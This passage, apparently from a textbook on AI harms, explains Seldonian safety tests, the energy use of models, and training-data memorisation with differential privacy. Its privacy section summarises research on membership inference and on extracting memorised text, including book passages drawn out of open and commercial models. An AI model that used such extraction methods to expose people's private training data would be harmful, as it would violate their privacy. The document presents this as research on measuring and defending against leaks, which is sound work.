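2. In candidate selection, it uses the first part to find the most accurate model that looks likely to pass the test. One version doubles the safety margin at this stage, because a model that barely passes on the first part will often fail on the second.
3. In the safety test, it uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm.
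4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The test needs separate data because candidate selection favours models that happen to look safe on the data used to select them. Testing on the same data would count that luck as evidence of safety.

"No solution found" can mean that the user asked for something impossible or supplied too little data. This result is acceptable when an existing procedure can continue, such as radiologists reading scans without the model. Thomas and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit cases where the system must make a decision anyway.

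Researchers tested Seldonian algorithms on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to *AI Safety*, a UMass web page about the work. The Seldonian algorithms kept the gap within their limit of 0.05 and never returned "no solution found".

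In a second experiment, Seldonian algorithms predicted whether a student's grade point average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Users of these algorithms can type in a definition, such as a requirement that the rates at which the model wrongly rejects men and women differ by at most 0.1. Over 250 trials, the algorithms reliably satisfied all five definitions without much loss of accuracy, once they had a reasonable amount of data. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition.

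The third experiment adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The standard algorithm penalized low blood sugar but often proposed treatments that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a treatment in 200 trials, and it found better treatments with one to five months of data. This is good evidence that a penalty can fail where a test on separate data succeeds, although the patients were simulated and the team did not intend either algorithm for clinical use.

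### The test in the five-hospital example

Suppose the company wants to show that its model misses at most 5% of diseased patients. Its 20,000 held-out scans include 2,000 with disease, and the model misses 70 of these, or 3.5%. That is under the limit, but the sample might have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Thomas and colleagues use, gives an upper bound for any measure that lies between 0 and 1:

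$$\text{upper bound}=\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of test cases, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 2,000 cases the margin is 2.7 percentage points, so the bound is about 6.2% and the company has to reject the model. With 10,000 cases and the same miss rate, the margin is 1.2 points, the bound is about 4.7%, and the model passes.

The extra cases would be expensive. Only 10,000 of the company's 100,000 scans show disease, and it used 8,000 of those for training, leaving 2,000. At a miss rate of 3.5%, it would need about 6,700 diseased scans that it had not trained on.

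The company could instead use a better formula with the original 2,000 cases. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of results, so its bound is conservative. For yes-or-no outcomes like these, an exact binomial calculation puts the bound at about 4.3%, and the model passes. However, the company must choose its formula before it sees the results. Thomas and colleagues also offer "quasi-Seldonian" versions that use Student's t-test, which needs less data but relies on an approximation.

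These calculations all assume that the test cases are drawn independently from the same population as future patients, and that the doctors' labels are correct. Passing the test therefore gives no assurance about a sixth hospital, or about the original five after they replace their scanners.

The guarantee also covers only one test. If the company tested 20 unsafe models, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64%. The 95% confidence also doesn't mean that 95% of the models that pass are safe. If all of a developer's candidates are unsafe, some will eventually pass, and all of those will be unsafe.

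Many companies now build on models that they did not train. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has already trained. These companies could still run the safety test and reject a model that fails, but they could not use candidate selection to find a better one.

### Harms without an agreed measure

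All four methods need a function g, but some harms have no g that people accept. Cheng and colleagues point out that converting raw data into numbers often discards its social and historical context, and that labels are stand-ins for what people care about. For example, a miss rate counts a missed slow-growing tumour the same as a missed aggressive one.

Several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so a Seldonian algorithm asked to satisfy them together should return "no solution found". People then have to choose between the definitions, and mathematics can at most help them work out what they would give up with each choice.

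Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, suggest accepting more kinds of evidence. They break each value into specific criteria and look for signs of these in numbers, working practices, or cues that users can see. They want the people affected to help settle conflicts between criteria, instead of leaving this to developers. Their framework is a proposal for assessing a system, and it cannot make people agree.

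It does help with a value such as contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision. The company could promise that every hospital will name someone to answer patients' complaints within 14 days. An auditor can check whether the hospitals do this, even though no change to the model's parameters would make it more likely.

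## How much energy do models use, and can they be designed to use less?

Energy use should be the easiest of the six harms to write a requirement for, because it can be metered. But it is hard to decide what to measure, and published estimates for similar AI tasks differ by a factor of ten.

### Where the energy goes

Schwartz and colleagues give a rough formula for the cost of producing a result R in machine learning:

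$$\text{Cost}(R)\ \propto\ E\cdot D\cdot H$$

Here E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training set, and H is the number of training runs developers make while trying out settings. H is easy to forget. If the company that sells scan classifiers trained 40 versions of its large network at 900 kWh each (an invented number, like the rest), it used 36,000 kWh. Its 500 kWh limit for training is ambiguous until someone decides whether it covers the discarded runs.

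Large models train on many graphics processors (GPUs) at once. In *Kareus*, Wu, Chung and Chowdhury (2026) divide a GPU's energy use into dynamic energy, which goes into calculation and memory access, and static energy, which the chip uses whenever it is on, even while it waits for data from another GPU. When they trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 16 GPUs, each training step took 5.6 seconds and used 26,745 joules (about 7.4 watt-hours), of which 20% was static.

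Each inference uses little energy, but the total grows for as long as the model is in use. If the company's large network used 0.3 Wh per scan, inference would overtake a 900 kWh training run after three million scans. Inference accounts for about three fifths of the energy Google uses for machine learning, according to a 2022 figure quoted in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026). Papers also repeat a 90% figure from Amazon Web Services, but *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2026) quotes it as inference's share of computing cost, while *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as inference's share of energy.

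A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. Then it generates the answer one token at a time. For every token, the GPU must read the model's parameters from memory again, along with stored results for all the earlier tokens, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

Batching reduces this waste. If a server handles 100 requests together, it reads the parameters once for all 100. Yang and Armour tested seven model configurations on an eight-GPU server. Handling one request at a time used 6.6 times as much energy per token, on average, as running full batches, because the server produced tokens 11 times more slowly while its power draw fell by a factor of only 1.5.

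Long answers use more energy because they contain more tokens and because later tokens take more energy than earlier ones. As stored results fill the memory, fewer requests fit into a batch. In tests with very long outputs, energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times higher in the last 8,000 tokens than in the first 8,000. Long prompts also increase energy use. Niu and colleagues found that, for a model with 70 billion parameters, lengthening prompts from about 2,000 tokens to up to 10,000 roughly tripled the energy per token.

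### What to count

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy of Google's Gemini app in normal service. They counted four things:

- the accelerators (GPUs and Google's own AI chips) while they work on requests;
- the ordinary processors and memory in the same machines;
- idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges in traffic or breakdowns;
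- cooling, power conversion and other overheads of the data centre.

The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, of which the active accelerators used about 0.14 Wh. The narrower method typical of earlier studies gave 0.10 Wh for the same prompt. That is lower than 0.14 Wh presumably because benchmarks keep their chips busier than a real service does.

Google's boundary still leaves out training, data storage, the outside network and the user's device. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts does not give the app's total consumption, because 0.24 Wh is a median and a minority of very long answers could use much of the energy. Even so, Google's figure is far more informative than the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published for an average ChatGPT prompt in 2025 without saying what it covered.

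The measurement boundary can change which machine appears to use less energy. Yang and Armour compared a small desktop computer with a workstation graphics card. The desktop used 0.61 times as much energy as the card when measured at the graphics processor, but 1.03 times as much when measured for the whole chip package. The card's sensor includes its memory, whereas the desktop's graphics-processor reading does not. An energy requirement therefore has to state the measurement boundary as well as the limit.

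### Eighty-six models on a meter

Yang and Armour have made the broadest comparison of capability and measured energy. It covers 86 models with downloadable weights, from eleven families, released between July 2024 and August 2026 and ranging from 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters. Many can run with or without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so the comparison includes 134 configurations.

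Yang and Armour tested each configuration on seven benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. They used six hardware platforms, from a consumer graphics card to a server with eight GPUs. They kept the machines fully loaded and read the energy from the chips' own sensors, so the measurements mostly exclude the energy used by host computers and cooling.

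The main comparison sorted models into three groups by the memory they need and tested each group on one platform. Of 82 configurations, only 21 were on the Pareto frontier for their group. For each of the other 61, some alternative scored at least as well while using less energy. The median excess in energy use was a factor of 2.6 to 4.8, depending on the group, and the largest was a factor of 27.

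These two configurations ran on the same graphics card:

| | Granite-4.2-30b, reasoning on | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the seven benchmarks | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| Energy for one pass through a benchmark | 1,307 Wh | 49 Wh |
| Parameters used for each token | 30 billion | about 4 billion |
| Electricity cost at $0.20 per kWh | 26 cents | 1 cent |

The 1,307 Wh figure is the energy for a pass through a whole benchmark of 60 to 2,073 items, not for one question. It is a geometric mean over the benchmarks, which keeps the heaviest one from dominating. Gemma scores higher and uses less energy, so on these two measures there is no reason to choose Granite in reasoning mode.

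The frontier is fairly stable. When Yang and Armour repeatedly resampled the benchmark questions and varied the energy readings, 18 of the 21 configurations stayed on it at least 85% of the time.

Reasoning mode explains part of the spread in energy use. In 44 comparisons with the same weights on the same hardware, turning it on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. In every memory group, at least one configuration without reasoning scored within five points of the top while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy.

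This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of reasoning, because the tests capped output length. Reasoning raised the share of answers cut off by the cap from 3% to 17%, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counted as wrong. With a cap above 32,000 tokens, four reasoning configurations gained 7 to 25 points on competition mathematics, using 1.1 to 6.1 times the energy. For the last doubling of the cap, one model used 1 Wh per extra point and another used 239 Wh. Whether more reasoning is worth the energy therefore depends on the model and the task, and has to be measured.

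Counting the tokens a model generates is a poor substitute for measuring its energy use. Ranking configurations by token count put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Two Gemma models generated almost the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

The results don't cover closed models or the largest open ones, and a lightly loaded server would use more energy per token. The results also come from benchmark questions, which are much shorter than the tasks people now give to agents.

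### Ways to use less

Lowering numerical precision saves energy with fewer drawbacks than almost any other method. Models commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and storing it in 8 bits halves the data the chip has to fetch. In 28 matched pairs, Yang and Armour found that 8-bit versions used 27% less energy, while the score changed by a median of −0.15 points. Niu and colleagues measured an energy saving of about 30% on a model with 405 billion parameters.

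Sparse expert models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Niu and colleagues report that Mixtral-8×7B used about as much energy per token as an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, and a half to a third as much as ordinary models of similar accuracy. Size matters less than one might expect, though. In the Llama 3 family, 70 times as many parameters meant 7.3 times as much energy per token. (Niu and colleagues describe this as energy rising faster than size, but their figures show the opposite.)

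Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, distilled a model that writes short summaries of computer code:

| Model | Summary score | Energy for the same test set |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.229 | 82,396 J |
| Most accurate student | 0.199 | 13,600 J |
| Most efficient acceptable student | 0.194 | 8,059 J |

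The student models used 83% and 90% less energy, but scored 13% and 15% lower. The score measures how closely the wording matches a reference summary, so it may miss errors that a programmer would care about. The team set 0.18 as the lowest acceptable score after reading samples, and noticed that the students did poorly on code that used specialised libraries. The energy figures also exclude training the students, so the chosen student saves energy overall only if people use it enough to offset that training.

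Other methods change how a finished model runs. Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, reviewed 123 studies of such methods. Some of the measured savings were:

- Up to 89% from stopping a programming model as soon as its code passed the tests.
- 31% from sending easy requests to small models and hard ones to large models, with better accuracy as well.
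- 22–24% from limiting the power of the GPUs that ran a 65-billion-parameter model, which made it 5–8% slower.

These figures come from different models, machines and baselines, and the review did not exclude studies for weak methods. Multiplying the figures would therefore not reliably predict a combined saving.

Running chips at a lower clock frequency can reduce the energy used in training without changing the model. Dynamic power rises roughly with the cube of clock frequency. A chip running 10% slower draws 27% less dynamic power but takes 11% longer to finish the job, so it uses 19% less dynamic energy and 11% more static energy. With the 80/20 split between dynamic and static energy in the example above, the total falls by about 13%. Chips that would otherwise wait for others can slow down without delaying the whole run.

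Wu and colleagues built a system that jointly chooses the GPU frequency, the timing of data transfers between GPUs, and the share of each chip that handles those transfers. Across ten workloads, it used 0–28.3% less energy than an existing method that adjusts only the frequency, with the same training time and a median saving of about 20%. In a simulation of training a 70-billion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs, the saving was 12–15%.

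Developers can also include energy when they search for good settings. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues wrote a tool that trains a model with some settings, measures its accuracy and energy use at inference, and uses the results so far to choose what to try next. It then estimates the Pareto frontier, the set of options where accuracy can't improve without using more energy. In one test, the tool adjusted only the batch size of a language model and made it 38 times as efficient as with a batch size of one. The search used 18.6 Wh, and the new batch size saved that much energy after 4,802 tokens. Only a service with enough traffic can get this gain, since the best batch contained 831 requests.

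A second test tried 200 of 7,680 possible designs for a small image classifier. Seven were on the frontier, meaning that no other design tried was both more accurate and more efficient. The most accurate of the seven classified 76% of images correctly. The most efficient used only 12% less energy per image but classified just 47% correctly.

### Should designers minimise energy or operations?

Schwartz and colleagues proposed in 2019 that papers report efficiency alongside accuracy. They recommended counting floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a model performs. They objected to measuring electricity use because it depends on the hardware, which makes comparisons between models from different laboratories unfair. Carbon emissions depend on both the hardware and the local grid. An operation count can be calculated from the model's design alone and is the same everywhere.

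Operation counts are an imperfect measure of energy use because they ignore the time and energy spent moving data. Among the image classifiers that Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues tested, energy use had a correlation of only 0.26 with the number of operations, but 0.79 with running time. Small models probably left much of the GPU idle, so doing less arithmetic saved little energy.

Barba Roque and colleagues used the same search to find small student models that minimised either the number of operations or predicted energy. For detecting duplicated code, a model that needed 2.4 billion operations used 4,423 J, while one that needed 0.2 billion used 8,001 J. Minimising predicted energy instead of operations cut the models' median energy by a third, from 5,356 J to 3,605 J, even though they performed more operations. (The paper reports a 39% reduction, which does not match its medians.)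 For predicting security flaws, the number of operations corresponded fairly well to energy use. Minimising predicted energy on that task raised the median from 10,506 J to 14,219 J, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So operation counts are sometimes good enough, but a designer can't tell when without measuring energy. The objection about hardware also looks weaker, because Yang and Armour ran the same models on four platforms whose energy use differed by a factor of about four, and the models' ranking was almost identical on each (a correlation of 0.99). All four platforms used Nvidia chips, so this might not hold for very different hardware. Measured energy is the obvious choice for a release requirement such as the scan company's 500 kWh limit, because the limit is on electricity. Operation counts are still useful for comparing designs that nobody has built yet.

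### Does efficiency reduce total use?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2026 that the energy needed for a given AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Total consumption still rose. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The IEA projects that all data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity demand.

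Total energy is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. If energy per task fell to a tenth while the total rose by half, the amount of work must have grown about 15-fold. This estimate is rough because AI-focused data centres also train models. Major providers reported about three times as many active users, so much of the growth must have had other causes. The IEA points to video generation, reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

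When an efficiency gain makes something cheaper or more useful, people may use more of it. Economists call this extra consumption the rebound effect. Suppose the scan company halves its energy per scan from 0.3 to 0.15 Wh. At three million scans a year, it expects to save 450 of its 900 kWh. If lower costs lead hospitals to run four million scans, the company uses 600 kWh and saves only 300, so the rebound cancels one third of the expected saving. At seven million scans, it would use 1,050 kWh, more than the original 900.

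The IEA's totals show that efficiency gains have not been enough to reduce energy consumption. They do not show how large the rebound is, because that depends on how much people would have used AI without the gains. Some growth would have happened anyway, as models became more capable and companies invested heavily. But people would very likely have used AI less if each task had taken ten times the energy, so at least part of the apparent saving was not real.

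A requirement to use no more than 0.15 Wh per scan could be met whether hospitals ran three million scans or seven million. Only a limit on total yearly energy use would prevent the increase, but it might do so by stopping hospitals from running useful scans.

### Developers already pay for electricity

A sceptic could argue that energy needs no special requirement because, unlike a privacy loss, it adds to the developer's own bills. This argument has some merit. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google cut the energy used by its median text prompt by a factor of 33 in one year, so commercial motives can evidently reduce energy use a lot.

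Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Yang and Armour estimate that accelerators with the throughput of one workstation card cost $24,000–34,000 to buy and $500–1,700 a year to power. Developers therefore have a strong reason to reduce computing time, which often saves energy too. They have much less reason to adopt measures such as power limits, which save energy but slow down expensive hardware.

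The price customers pay to rent computing may not reflect energy use at all. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 220 professional tasks. One model used 68% less energy than another at nearly the same cost and completion time, although the two ran on different chips. In another test, running the same model on eight GPUs instead of one cut completion time by 22% but used 3.2 times as much energy.

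The electricity bill can also leave out harm to other people. The clearest case is emissions that no tax or permit scheme covers. At the emissions rate that Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues used for British electricity, a 900 kWh training run causes about 214 kg of carbon dioxide. Assuming $100 of damage per tonne, a $180 electricity bill would leave out about $21 of damage. Adding this cost to the bill would be fair, but it would hardly change what the company does. On a coal-heavy grid, the missing cost would be several times higher. The IEA expects emissions from data centres worldwide to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

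The developer's electricity bill may also leave out some of the cost of new power lines and power stations. A large data centre can force a utility to build these where supply is tight, and other customers may pay part of the cost through higher prices. If there is spare capacity, the data centre can instead lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more electricity. How much the developer's bill reflects these effects depends on how regulators set tariffs.

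## Why do models retain personal data, and what does a privacy guarantee cost?

A company that trains a model pays for the electricity, but it may never find out if the model reveals that a particular patient had cancer. Such a leak is possible because training can store details of individual records in the model's parameters.

### How training stores a record

Suppose one of the scan company's 80,000 training scans shows a kind of tumour that appears nowhere else in the data, and the model gives it a 0.1 probability of disease. The logistic loss on that scan is 2.30. No pattern in the other scans would help, but training can adjust some of the network's millions of parameters until it outputs 0.99 for this scan and hardly changes for the rest. The loss on the scan then falls to 0.01, and the average over all scans falls by about 0.00003. Gradient descent makes this adjustment even though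 the gain is tiny.

Language models gain more from storing details. If a phone number appears in one document, a good grasp of English does not help to predict its digits. Storing the number reduces the model's loss per digit from 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), which is the loss from guessing, to almost zero.

Models do not have room to store everything. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025, *How much do language models memorize?*) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter by using random data, which contain no patterns to learn. Models trained on real text memorised it until they reached capacity, then retained less about individual texts as they began to generalise. If the same figure holds for larger models, one with 27 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens has less than 0.01 bits of capacity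 per token, so it could store only a small part of its training text word for word.

### Feldman's argument that some memorising is necessary

Could a better algorithm reach the same accuracy without storing anything about individuals? Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for many classification problems it could not. The argument has five premises:

1. Categories consist of many subgroups, most of them rare. Pictures of birds, for example, cover numerous species, angles and backgrounds.
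2. The algorithm does not know in advance how common each subgroup is, and it often cannot classify a subgroup well before it has seen an example.
3. In a dataset of n examples, some subgroups appear exactly once. A few of these make up about 1/n of all cases, so fitting the example will help with future cases. Others are so rare that fitting it gains almost nothing.
4. A single example does not show how rare its subgroup is.
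5. Subgroups with a frequency of around 1/n together make up a substantial share of future cases.

It follows that an algorithm can approach the best possible accuracy only by fitting the one-off examples, including the useless ones. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model is much more likely to get it right when the example is in the training data:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i\mid\text{trained with example }i]-\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i\mid\text{trained without it}]$$

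A difference above 0.5, for example, would count. Feldman illustrates how much accuracy is lost without memorising, using 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups. The tenth most common subgroup is a tenth as frequent as the most common one, the hundredth is a hundredth as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup, and each one that the algorithm fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error, where n is the number of examples. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit these examples would end up about 7 percentage points above it.

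The argument fails if few subgroups have frequencies near 1/n, or if the algorithm can infer a rare example's label from the other data. Memorising also makes the model worse when someone has mislabelled an ordinary example, such as a healthy scan that resembles thousands of correctly labelled ones. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

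The premise that useful and useless examples look alike is also doubtful for some personal data. One person's phone number, for example, clearly will not help to predict another's. In addition, the theory concerns labels. A model may need to retain the fact that scans like a particular patient's indicate disease, but that does not mean anyone should be able to extract that patient's scan or name from the model.

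### Memorisation, membership and extraction

In work on language models, memorisation usually means that someone could reconstruct specific training data by examining the model in some way. Extraction means recovering that data from the model's outputs, so a successful extraction proves memorisation, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can do harm even if nobody recovers the record. If a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, knowing that someone's scan was in the data reveals that they had cancer.

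Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to find out how well a strong test can detect whether a text was in a model's training data. They measured the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing. For models that went through their data once, as is common, the figure ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Repetition made models more vulnerable. When a small model saw half of the data twice instead of all of it once, the figure rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The main tests used 128 comparison models each, which few outsiders could afford to train for a large language model.

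Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between successful membership inference and successful extraction, so a company that tests for one still has to test for the other.

### How much text do large models retain?

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the data, and when the prompt contains more of it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that language models memorise from 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences.

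An average can hide wide variation, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books, half chosen at random and half by hand, including popular titles and books involved in a lawsuit. For passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that a model would follow 50 tokens of the text with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. Reaching even 0.1% requires an average probability of about 87% for each token. In books published after the models' training, almost nothing was extractable except copyright notices and famous quotations.

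Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of sampled sequences from the collection that contains these books. But its results for single books varied enormously. This table gives the share of two books that lies in passages a model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
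| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on both books. Cooper and colleagues also obtained a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B. The results for most of the 200 books were closer to those for *Sandman Slim*.

Commercial models retain long passages too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-verbatim blocks of *Harry Potter* as long as 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all four. People who aren't trying to extract anything should see much less. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) found that natural sentences drew out far less training text than prompts taken from the training data.

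These studies are an imperfect guide to the risk for personal data. Many copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* circulate online, while a private email may appear in the training data only once, so the figures for *Sandman Slim* are probably closer to the usual risk. But a low average risk does little to help the people whose records a model does reproduce. Stanford HAI finds that the standardised data needed to track privacy over time do not exist, so no one can say whether the problem is shrinking.

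### What differential privacy guarantees

Tests like these can detect leaks in a model, but they cannot rule out a successful future attack. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of the training procedure that limits every attack, including ones not yet invented.

Call two datasets neighbours if they are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

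$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Either dataset can be D, so the limit applies in both directions. A smaller ε means one record can make less difference to the output. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference, and the model cannot learn anything from the data.

The δ allows for rare failures and should be well below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published one random patient's record out of 80,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/80,000, even though it would always expose somebody.

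With δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. Suppose the company trains its model this way with ε = 2, and an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a certain patient's scan was in the data. Training is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to produce any given model with the scan as without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model can raise the insurer's odds to at most 7.4 to 99, or a probability of about 7%. This limit would hold even if the insurer had every other scan and unlimited computing power.

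| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can rise | A 1% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

These are upper bounds, and real attacks usually achieve much less. Still, a developer who advertises "differential privacy" with ε = 8 has guaranteed very little privacy to any one person.

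People can't weaken the guarantee by computing something from the model, unless they use the original data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this post-processing invariance. But the guarantee is weaker for someone with several records, because ε becomes k times as large for a person with k records. It also doesn't cover what a model learns from other people. If their scans show that a certain shadow means cancer, the model can diagnose a patient whose scan was never in the data.

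### Private gradient descent

Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, adapted gradient descent to meet this definition. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of examples and compute the gradient $g_i$ for each one separately.
2. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, and divide by the batch size L.
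4. Move the parameters against the result, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

In symbols, the clipped gradient and the noisy average are

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}\qquad\qquad \tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i\bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

where σ sets the amount of noise. For example, take a model with one parameter, C = 1, and a batch of four scans with gradients 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 12. The last scan is the one with the strange tumour. In ordinary training, the average is 3.25, almost all of it due to that scan. Clipping reduces the 12 to 1, so the sum is 2 with the scan and 1 without it. If σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and it becomes hard to tell from one step whether the scan was there.

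Noise of that size also hides much of what the model could learn from the other three scans. In a batch a thousand times as large, with the same mix of gradients, the sum would be 2,000 and the noise would still have a standard deviation of 1. Private training therefore needs huge batches, which take more computation.

A developer chooses a maximum total ε in advance, called the privacy budget, and must stop training before the running total exceeds it. Abadi and colleagues also invented a tighter way to calculate the total, which lets a developer train longer or add less noise under the same budget.

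Clipping and noise reduce memorisation by limiting the influence of any one example. If Feldman is right, they must also reduce accuracy on rare cases. Feldman cites older results in which private training cut accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a harder image dataset.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model, in September 2025. Sinha and McKenna (2025) called it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*. The technical report, *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, and each training step used about 518,000 sequences.

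The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document or a person. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. Under the rule for groups, a passage that occurs seven times has an ε of up to 14, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of 1.2 million. Most documents appeared fewer than three times.

Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, whether exact or approximate. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text. But VaultGemma did worse than Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, on standard tests:

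| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (reasoning about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna describe VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. The largest loss is in general knowledge, where limiting what a model can learn from any single passage should do the most harm.

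VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check the statements against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data but about twice as large. The software often disagreed with human checkers, but people also found more errors with private training in a smaller check of other models. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A hospital might reasonably worry more about invented facts than about a lower score.

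Developers can limit the loss of accuracy by using private training only for fine-tuning, a later stage on a smaller dataset. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, private fine-tuning with ε = 8 made it slightly less accurate on science topics than ordinary fine-tuning did, with 53.5% of its statements correct instead of 56.1%. On AI topics that were mostly new to the model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct statements from 32.9% to 37.7%. After private fine-tuning the share was 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful about those topics. Private fine-tuning also does not protect people whose data were in the original training set.

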